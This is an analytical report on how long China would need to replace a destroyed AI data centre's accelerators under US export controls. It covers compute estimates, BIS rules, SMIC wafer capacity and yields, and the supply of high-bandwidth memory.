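# China's capacity to replace destroyed AI accelerators under US export controls

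## What a destroyed cluster contains and what China may not buy

AI accelerators are the chips used to train and run large AI models. Chinese firms get some from Huawei and smaller Chinese designers. Most of the rest are made by the American company Nvidia, and Chinese firms buy them legally, buy them from smugglers or rent computing time on them in other countries. Since October 2022 the United States has limited both sources with export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before supplying certain goods to certain buyers.

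The export controls slow China's AI build-up. If China lost one of its large AI data centres, they would also affect where it could get a hundred thousand replacement accelerators, and how soon.

The time China would need to replace destroyed accelerators matters to strategists because it affects how well a threat to destroy them deters. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage it. Under MAIM, a country that can rebuild its computing power in weeks has much less to fear than one that needs a year.

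### Inside an accelerator, and around it

An accelerator contains several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, delivers data fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Logic and memory both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Advanced packaging is the process of joining these parts. Manufacturers cannot make one logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, so designers now put several in each package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable accelerator in 2025, also has two logic dies, of roughly 665 square millimetres each.

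A shortage of any one part stops production of the finished product, even for Chinese-branded chips. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's 910C contained logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and in Epoch's model it uses up the stockpile during 2026. An operator that loses a hall full of 910Cs may therefore be unable to replace them with the same chip, even from Huawei.

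A cluster for training the largest models wires tens of thousands of these packages together. The network matters a lot because accelerators at that scale spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. The cluster also needs servers, a building, cooling and power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which uses satellite images to profile SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, reports that crews began clearing land in February 2025, installed chillers, batteries and gas turbines, and had a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors running by October. Chinese sites have taken longer. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reports that the first buildings at a campus in Inner Mongolia took roughly a year each from clearing to operation, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives about two years per building for a Huawei site in the same region.

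The US chip controls do not cover chillers, transformers or concrete. If the building is destroyed along with the racks, construction could easily take longer than finding chips, in which case export controls would not determine how long replacement takes. They do when the building survives or a spare one is ready. Epoch allows about three months to fit out a finished hall with servers, so any chip delay beyond that delays the whole project.

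### Counting computing power in H100e

Accelerators differ too much in performance for a plain count to be a useful measure. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, reaches about 15% of the H100's rate. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip tally published in April 2026 by the China-policy newsletter ChinaTalk, lists 1,495,352 H20s bought by Chinese customers. At the tally's exact ratio of 0.1496, those chips equal about 224,000 H100e.

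The tally also implies 0.77 H100e for an Ascend 910C and about 2.5 for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. An operator who lost one B200 would need more than three 910Cs, or about seventeen H20s, to restore the same arithmetic throughput. The replacements would also need more power. Epoch's profiles list the Ulanqab campus, which probably runs on 910Cs, at 221 megawatts for 123,000 H100e, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100e, while Colossus 2 needs less than half as much per H100e.

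H100e leaves out memory, networking and software, so it can understate or overstate how useful a chip is. The H20 has a weak logic die but unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, the running of a finished model for users. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts the site's computing equipment at 169 megawatts, almost exactly the same as Huawei's at Horinger, but its H20s add up to only 32,000 H100e, compared with 81,000 at Horinger. H100e therefore greatly understates how much losing Zhangbei would hurt a company that serves chatbots. It probably overstates the usefulness of Ascend chips, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less out of the hardware. H100e is still the only unit in which anyone has counted both countries' accelerators.

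### What each country holds

Installed compute is all the computing capacity a country's firms and state already hold. Monthly supply is the new capacity they receive each month from every source. A strike destroys part of the installed compute, and the owner has to replace it from the monthly supply.

Estimates of China's installed compute at the end of 2025 agree fairly well. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e. Its *Geopolitics of AI* describes this as roughly a third of the Chinese total, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk counts 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China, for a total of 1.8 million. Including the slightly over 1 million that Chinese firms rent abroad brings ChinaTalk's total to 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

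ChinaTalk and Epoch give different figures for China's share of the world's AI compute, mostly because ChinaTalk includes machines rented in Malaysia and elsewhere. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the roughly 20 million that chip designers had sold by then, whereas Epoch says that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. Without the rented machines, ChinaTalk's figure falls to 9%, which is the right share to use for a loss on Chinese soil.

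Nick Corvino, in the demand-side half of the same ChinaTalk project, also reached about 2.8 million by working back from the computing power needed to train and serve Chinese models. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because his result depends heavily on how much of the installed fleet is operating at any moment. He assumes 20%, but considers 10 to 30% plausible, and each percentage point changes his result by roughly 186,000. A different but equally defensible assumption could have put the two estimates more than a million apart.

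Newer figures are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's access at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 1 million of that was remote, which leaves 3.6 million in China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) puts rentals at about a fifth of the supply as of November. If its figure of 1.2 million H100e covers all rentals, as the context suggests, China has about 6 million in total and nearly 5 million at home. Some of the rise since April comes from a new model ChinaTalk built in between, not from added hardware, so the difference between the estimates does not measure a year's supply. A fair working figure for late 2026 is about 4 million H100e on Chinese soil, give or take a million.

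The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 by Epoch's count. Applied to the 20 million, that share gives about 14 million H100e at the start of 2026. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026, so American installed compute should end the year above 30 million. The investor newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which relays Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, up from before. It also reports that China receives 18% of the world's accelerators by number but under 10% of their computing power. Google alone held about 5 million H100e when Epoch published *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, more than most estimates give for all of China today. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives OpenAI 1.7 million in 2025, close to the total then installed in China.

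Individual American and Chinese sites differ by more than the national totals do. The table's American figures come from Epoch AI's data-centre directory as of the end of November 2026. The Chinese figures come from Epoch's site profiles and its change log, *AI data centers updates*.

| Largest US sites | H100e | Documented Chinese sites | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | VNET Bayin Ulanqab (possibly ByteDance) | 123,000 |
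| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | Huawei Horinger | 81,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 48,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 |

The Chinese column does not cover every site in the country, and a larger undisclosed one may exist. The figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November after revising its view of which chips are inside. Still, the largest American site has about twelve times the computing power of the largest documented Chinese one. Ulanqab should grow to 388,000 H100e by late 2027, but Epoch finds that the computing power of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

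The two losses are similar as shares of installed compute. Colossus 2 is a little under 5% of the American stock and Ulanqab about 3% of the Chinese one, so neither loss would cripple the country. The asymmetry appears only when each loss is divided by monthly supply, which gives the months of supply lost. If China's supply were 50,000 H100e a month (a purely illustrative figure), replacing Ulanqab's 123,000 H100e would take about two and a half months of supply. At 150,000 a month, it would take less than one.

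The struck project would wait longer than that for replacements, because other firms want the same chips. Its rebuild time is the loss divided by the monthly supply it can obtain. If the state diverted half of all new accelerators to Ulanqab, replacement would take five months instead of two and a half. With a tenth of the supply, it would take about two years. Refilling the site with 910Cs would require about 160,000 of them.

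### What the US rules cut off

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued two rules that restricted both of China's sources of accelerators by limiting sales of the strongest finished chips and of tools for making advanced chips. The limit on finished chips depended on both arithmetic performance and the speed of a chip's links to other chips, so Nvidia almost immediately got around it by slowing the links and selling the modified chips as the A800 and H800. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of these chips within a year.

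The October 2023 revision closed that gap. BIS replaced link speed with performance density as the test, according to the law-firm summary *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023). It also required sellers to give notice before exporting chips just under the new limit. It added more equipment for making chips below a 16-nanometre threshold to the controls, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties. The chip rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). From then on, companies with headquarters in China needed a licence wherever they took delivery. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026)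 summarises.

Limits on chipmaking tools affect China's ability to replace destroyed accelerators at least as much as limits on chips do. A ban on finished accelerators removes one option for buying replacements, while a ban on tools restricts how much Chinese factories can make each month, both before and after a loss. Emergency spending cannot raise that output quickly.

In December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as a separate component, including the stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. Until then Huawei could combine logic dies with foreign memory in its own packages. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's remaining Samsung HBM in 2026 came from a stockpile dating to the end of 2024, and the other foreign memory available to it was smuggled.

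Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits and sold it in China until April 2025, when Washington restricted it too. It was the last Nvidia accelerator that Chinese firms could order in bulk without a licence. The H20 accounts for a modest 224,000 H100e in the statistics, but its fast memory had made it a main source of inference capacity. In ChinaTalk's view, the restriction pushed buyers towards smugglers.

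In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its export controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows applications to be considered for the H200, an Nvidia chip with the H100's arithmetic rate and more memory, and for comparable products such as AMD's MI325X. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, production for China may not take foundry capacity away from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government can stop granting licences at any time, and it would have strong reason to do so if a Chinese cluster had just been destroyed in a crisis. Licensed H200s add to China's supply in peacetime, but it would be unwise to count on them to replace a destroyed cluster.

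The latest rule, released by BIS on 16 November 2026 and in force three days later, covers rented compute. The 2023 rule did not plainly forbid Chinese firms to use Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre, and once they discovered this, capacity grew in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre abroad that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. ChinaTalk converts this to about 760 H100s. Ulanqab is some 160 times larger than that threshold, so an operator who lost it could not move the work to Johor without US approval. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires licences for shipments of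 certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had already declined to enforce.

The rule has gaps. Data centres inside the United States are exempt for now, so a Chinese firm may still rent computing capacity there. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next video, is also exempt. The rule's legal basis is open to question as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and that BIS had pressed Congress for a law to extend its authority. ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

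The November rule also ends a form of self-certification that foundries and packaging firms used to clear chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad. TSMC and Samsung have already begun to hold back shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. BIS may still license some of those orders, but any logic die it does not license will have to be made in China. For advanced chips, that means mainly SMIC, the country's leading foundry.

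## Logic dies: what SMIC can make without the newest lithography

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes China's best logic dies without the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC, Samsung and Intel use to print their finest layers. A chip factory builds circuits in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light in SMIC's machines has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Epoch AI expects China's own EUV machines to arrive only after 2030.

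### Printing fine lines with older machines

One DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, but a 7 nm-class chip needs some lines no more than half that distance apart. ("7 nm" is a trade label for a generation of processes and no longer refers to any dimension on the chip.) SMIC makes these denser lines by patterning the same layer repeatedly. In double patterning, it prints a row of ridges, coats them with a thin film, strips the film from the tops and then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls for each ridge. The walls guide the etching of the final lines, which are twice as dense as the printed ones. Repeating the procedure gives four lines per ridge.

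*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the tightest wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor are 32.5 nanometres apart, which is consistent with quadruple patterning. The wires in the next two layers are 38 and 40 nanometres apart, consistent with double patterning. The tightest wires in TSMC's comparable N6 process are about 40 nanometres apart and do not need quadruple patterning.

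Repeated patterning requires more masks (the stencils for the light), and every pass has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. The extra passes also take up machine time, so a factory with a fixed number of machines can process fewer wafers. Each extra step is another chance to ruin a die. In an emergency the Chinese state could cover the added cost, but it could not quickly make up for the lost throughput and yield.

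SMIC has shipped three generations of 7 nm-class chips, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. Huawei returned to making its own phone processors with N+2 in 2023. A TechInsights teardown, reported in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), established that the later Kirin 9030 uses N+3. SMIC also uses N+3 for the Ascend 950, Huawei's main accelerator of 2026. N+4 is still to come, so the density below is Ahmad and Wagner's estimate of what it could reach.

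| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Ascend 950 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 138 | Probably the Ascend 970, due in late 2028 |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Nvidia's Rubin |

SMIC's N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which can use EUV. That is an achievement, but N6 is several generations old, and TechInsights places N+3 well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC, Nvidia's current supplier, fits twice as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two through 2030 because TSMC will keep improving too. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 will be harder than N+3 was, since more layers will need quadruple patterning and the process will have less margin for error.

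To match Nvidia's transistor count, a Chinese designer therefore needs about twice the silicon. Power efficiency lags too. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on one watt, although some of that difference comes from core design rather than SMIC's process.

### How many wafers SMIC can start

SMIC does not publish its capacity at 7 nm, and outside estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of three. The most widely used estimates come from SemiAnalysis. Its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis modelled these figures for SMIC alone and calls them conservative. Adjusted for wafer size, 60,000 a month would be about 12% of SMIC's total capacity, which AnySilicon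 gives as 1.097 million 8-inch equivalents a month. It would also be about 7% of 2024 world capacity at 7 nm and below, which SMM's *Semiconductor capacity will exceed 10 million wafers by 2028* gives as 850,000 a month, citing the industry association SEMI.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower number in February 2026. Citing unnamed sources, it said that China as a whole produced fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Some of the sources also mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030.

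The investment bank UBS's estimate seems to fall in between, but it is ambiguous. Based on talks with people in the industry, UBS gave figures for China's "advanced" factories of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* takes these figures to cover everything from 28 nm down, so SMIC's 7 nm lines would account for only part of them. The figures may also be capacity added each year rather than total capacity, because UBS describes them as "capacity expansion".

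Nikkei and SemiAnalysis may both be right if one counts wafers produced and the other counts machines installed. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so some purchases would not form working production lines in 2026. He did not say which lines he meant. A factory in that position has more installed capacity than it can use. The 60,000 figure is therefore best read as the high case for late 2026 and the 20,000 figure as the low case, though the low case is probably out of date if SMIC has kept roughly to its plans. TrendForce (2025) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC meant to double its 7 nm capacity during the year.

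Other Chinese factories may add to this later. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, and Ahmad and Wagner say it is doing so on government orders. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Huawei's own plans are bigger. It bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. The Financial Times expected one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips to open by the end of 2025, followed by two more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* notes that the factories' ownership is unclear but that together they could exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines. Two other companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan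 Guangmao, are building pilot lines.

None of these projects had made much difference by August 2026, when SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. It is best to assume that Huawei's factories would supply no dies to replace a cluster lost this winter, but they could matter as much as SMIC for one lost in 2028.

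### From a wafer to an Ascend 950

Wafers are of no use to a data centre until they become working dies, and the share that works depends heavily on die size. A stray particle or a misprinted line usually ruins the die it lands on, and a large die is a bigger target. If defects fall at random, the yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the average number of defects per unit of area.

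Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls as dies get larger, using an older Huawei phone processor, the 137 mm² Kirin 9020. It assumes that 70% of these dies work, which implies a defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre. The Ascend 950 contains two logic dies of roughly 400 mm² each, and at the same defect density about 35% of dies that size would work.

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 dies of that size, after subtracting the incomplete ones at the edge. At a 35% yield, about 50 of them work, which is enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch's production estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million chips of this type. Making their logic dies takes about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month, which is 6% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis gives SMIC for 2026. If packaging ruined a fifth of the chips, SMIC would need about 4,500 wafers a month.

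The same arithmetic explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. At the same defect density, only 18% of the older Ascend 910C's 665 mm² dies would work, so a wafer would yield seven 910Cs, or about 5.5 H100e. A wafer of Ascend 950s yields about 12.5 H100e, even though each chip is weaker than a 910C.

All of this depends on the 70%, and the few reported yields are less encouraging. Bloomberg put the yield on the largest dies of Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei that uses the N+2 process, at roughly 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that SMIC's 7 nm process yielded about 30%, a figure repeated in VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*. This estimate is very hard to interpret because it doesn't specify a die size. It is close to Epoch's 35% if it refers to large AI dies, but if it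 refers to phone-sized dies, the formula gives only 3% for a 400 mm² die.

| Yield of a 400 mm² die | Ascend 950s per wafer | Wafers a month for 1.07 million chips | Share of 60,000 | Share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25 | 3,600 | 6% | 18% |
| 20% | 14 | 6,200 | 10% | 31% |
| 10% | 7 | 12,500 | 21% | 62% |
| 3% | 2 | 42,000 | 70% | More than all of it |

The formula somewhat underestimates how many accelerator dies are usable, because accelerators consist of many identical cores and a designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the die as a lesser product. SMIC's engineers have also had time to improve yields since those estimates. The bottom row is therefore unlikely, but the published evidence does not rule it out.

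Estimates of capacity and yield also depend on each other. Suppose Huawei needs 30 million phone processors a year (an illustrative figure, though its phones do sell in the tens of millions) on top of 1.07 million Ascend 950s. With Epoch's yields, SMIC could make both from about 11,000 wafers a month, well within Nikkei's figure of 20,000. If only 30% of the phone dies worked, the same output would take about 60,000 wafers a month, SemiAnalysis's entire capacity estimate. Huawei's known sales are therefore compatible with either low capacity and high yields or high capacity and low yields. Without other evidence, it would be a mistake to combine the high estimates of both and conclude that SMIC has enormous spare capacity.

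### Who would have to give up wafers

SMIC has too few idle production lines to replace a lost cluster by switching them on. It ran at 93.7% of capacity across all its factories in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce (2026) reports that it was aiming for 95%. Much of the extra demand came from simpler parts for AI servers, such as power-management chips, so the figure does not show exactly how full the 7 nm lines were. One sign that they were busy is that Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of 7 nm capacity a more immediate problem for China than its ability to design chips.

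SMIC would therefore have to make fewer chips for another customer to produce extra Ascend dies. Cambricon wants to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, and if its yields are as low as Bloomberg reported, it uses a lot of silicon for each working chip. Taking its wafers would mostly move computing power from one Chinese buyer to another, since ByteDance and Alibaba want Cambricon's chips for their own data centres. It would speed up rebuilding a particular site but add little to the national total.

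The wafers now used for phone processors are a better reserve. SMIC has so far given Ascend dies a fairly low share of its advanced wafers, because small phone dies yield better and make more business sense. A wafer holds about 460 dies the size of a Kirin 9020, of which about 320 would work at Epoch's assumed yield. Ten million phone processors therefore use about 31,000 wafers, which could instead supply the logic for nearly 800,000 Ascend 950s. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to make so many phone chips, since TSMC can still make them for Oppo and Xiaomi. Huawei would lose money and market share by giving up these wafers, but Beijing would probably be willing to impose those losses in a national emergency.

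According to VnEconomy, citing Nikkei, the state already coordinates who gets the planned additional output, with Huawei receiving the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, Moore Threads and others. After a strike, officials would probably need to change the priorities in an existing allocation system, which is much easier than setting one up.

Patel and colleagues believe that in 2025 Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and server processors from TSMC, both of which an AI cluster needs. If tighter American rules cut off that route, SMIC would have to make those chips on the same lines as the accelerators, leaving less capacity for accelerators. Even when wafers are available, they take months to pass through the factory, so changing priorities does not shorten the first part of the wait.

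### The dies that came from TSMC

Until recently, Huawei could get logic dies without relying on SMIC. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US export controls, but in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from this source and say the purchases violated the controls.

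If every die had ended up in a working 910C, the stockpile would have been enough for 1.45 million of them, or about 1.1 million H100e. That is more than all the Chinese-made accelerators in ChinaTalk's tally combined. SMIC would have needed about 200,000 wafers to make as many dies at an 18% yield, which is more than three months of its entire advanced capacity even using SemiAnalysis's 2026 figure.

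Huawei used its TSMC dies quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and projected 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Together these chips contain about 2 million dies, some of them from SMIC, and packaging will have ruined more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out within nine months, by June 2026. Even if it lasts until the end of 2026, as Epoch estimates, Huawei can hardly count on it to replace a cluster lost from now on.

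A new stockpile of SMIC-made dies may have started to form. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would make enough logic dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, well above the number of accelerators that Huawei could finish with the memory it had. Actual output may have differed, and SMIC may have used the wafers for phone chips instead. But bare dies keep well, and having them in stock would save Huawei the months it takes to process new wafers.

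### Imported machines and spare parts

SMIC's lines run largely on foreign equipment. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7 nm-class logic, could still be shipped to China, even to certain SMIC factories. They add that Washington signals new controls well in advance and often exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers, whose governments follow about six months later or not at all. This gives SMIC time to order years' worth of machines. Restricted tools can also reach China through third countries, because Japan and the Netherlands do not control re-exports.

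Stockpiling has protected SMIC's expansion better than a list of banned machines would suggest, but SMIC still depends on foreign equipment, as Zhao's remark about missing equipment shows. A shortage of one type of machine leaves the rest of a production line idle. Huawei has founded its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, but replacing all of them will take years.

Destroying an AI cluster would not damage SMIC's machines, so its ability to make replacement chips would depend mainly on keeping them running. Lithography and etching machines need regular servicing and a steady supply of parts. After an attack on a Chinese data centre, the United States would have good reason to press Japan and the Netherlands to cut off both. If they did, SMIC's output would decline as parts wore out, probably over many months. The speed of the decline would depend on SMIC's stock of spares,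 which outsiders can only guess at. Some components would still arrive. Patel and colleagues point to VAT Group in Switzerland, a country without matching controls, as a supplier that American measures would not stop.

Replacing the 123,000 H100e at Ulanqab would take about 246,000 Ascend 950s. At Epoch's yield, their logic dies would require just under 10,000 wafers, which SMIC could make in five days at 60,000 wafers a month or about two weeks at 20,000. At a 10% yield, production would take between two and a half and seven weeks. At 3%, it would take about two months at the higher capacity and almost six at the lower. These estimates all assume that SMIC makes nothing else.

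Logic dies are therefore unlikely to delay the replacement of a single site in 2026 or 2027. The margin could shrink later, because Huawei wants the Ascend 970 to perform four times as well as the 950, and N+4 should increase density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement would have to come from using more silicon, perhaps three times as much per chip. Epoch AI notes that the bottleneck could also move to SMIC's wafers if Huawei paired more computing power with each gigabyte of memory. For now, Huawei would run out of high-bandwidth memory first in most of these cases.

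## High-bandwidth memory: the part in shortest supply

At its 2026 production rate, China would need about a year to make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to replace the chips at the Ulanqab campus. Refilling the site would take about 246,000 Ascend 950s, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers can supply enough HBM in 2026 for only about 240,000 of the 950DT version. Huawei can also use stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM, and slower kinds of memory that Chinese factories make in bulk.

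### Building a stack

HBM consists of stacked dies (chips) of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each DRAM wafer and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between dies. The manufacturer then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres and cuts it into dies. It stacks eight or twelve of these on a base die and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. It tests the dies before stacking and the whole stack afterwards.

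Stacking multiplies losses because one bad layer usually spoils the stack. If each layer, together with its joints, works with probability p, a stack of n layers has the yield

Y = pⁿ

An eight-layer stack works only if every layer does, so a drop in yield per layer from 96% to 84% cuts the share of working stacks from 72% to 25%. Testing dies before stacking removes most of the bad ones, but it doesn't show which joints will fail, and one failed joint can waste a whole stack of good dies.

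Those two cases are close to the yields that sources gave Reuters in October 2026. The story, carried by The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, puts ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, at 20 to 30% on its newest HBM and the South Korean market leader SK Hynix at around 70%. If these figures are for finished eight-layer stacks, which the story doesn't specify, CXMT's yield per layer is about 84%, only about twelve percentage points below SK Hynix's. Raising it to 90% would lift CXMT's stack yield to 43%, while moving to twelve layers at 84% would halve the stack yield to about 12%.

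### What the bandwidth is for

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. If a chip holds 80 GB of weights, it can read them 50 times a second with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, but only 20 times with 1.6, however fast its logic die is. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the weights for many answers, but it still has to read every user's record separately.

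Processing the user's prompt, a stage called prefill, needs far less bandwidth. The chip works on thousands of tokens together, so it uses each weight thousands of times after reading it once. Training on existing text is similar. But training that relies on reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, because the model produces large numbers of long answers and then learns from their scores.

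### The foreign stockpile

Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 GB each before the US restriction of December 2024 took effect. Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of them directly to Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator designers. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the rule and the deadline for full compliance. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million accelerators before packaging losses, or 1.3 million at the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes.

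Epoch estimates how much of the stockpile remained at the start of 2026 by subtracting what Huawei had already used. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. Making roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025 would have taken about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used memory smuggled in during 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips and brings the total for 2026 to 430,000.

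The result is sensitive to Huawei's assumed share. At 70%, the original stockpile would have had enough left for only 150,000 910Cs, and at 90%, enough for 410,000. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, a year earlier than Epoch does.

If Huawei started 2026 with enough high-bandwidth memory for 430,000 910Cs and used it evenly over the year, it entered December with enough for about 36,000. Those would replace less than a quarter of Ulanqab. This estimate leaves out any emergency reserve Beijing may have ordered. But the old stacks are of little use outside the 910C. They are too slow and too small for the 950DT, which takes four stacks of at least 24 GB. Huawei is also running out of TSMC dies for the 910C.

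### What CXMT and XMC can make

Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will have to get most of its HBM from CXMT. SemiAnalysis estimates how many wafers CXMT assigns to HBM, and Epoch AI uses these estimates to model Huawei's supply.

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafer starts per month | Share of its DRAM wafers | Share of HBM output going to Huawei (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | not given | not given |
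| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

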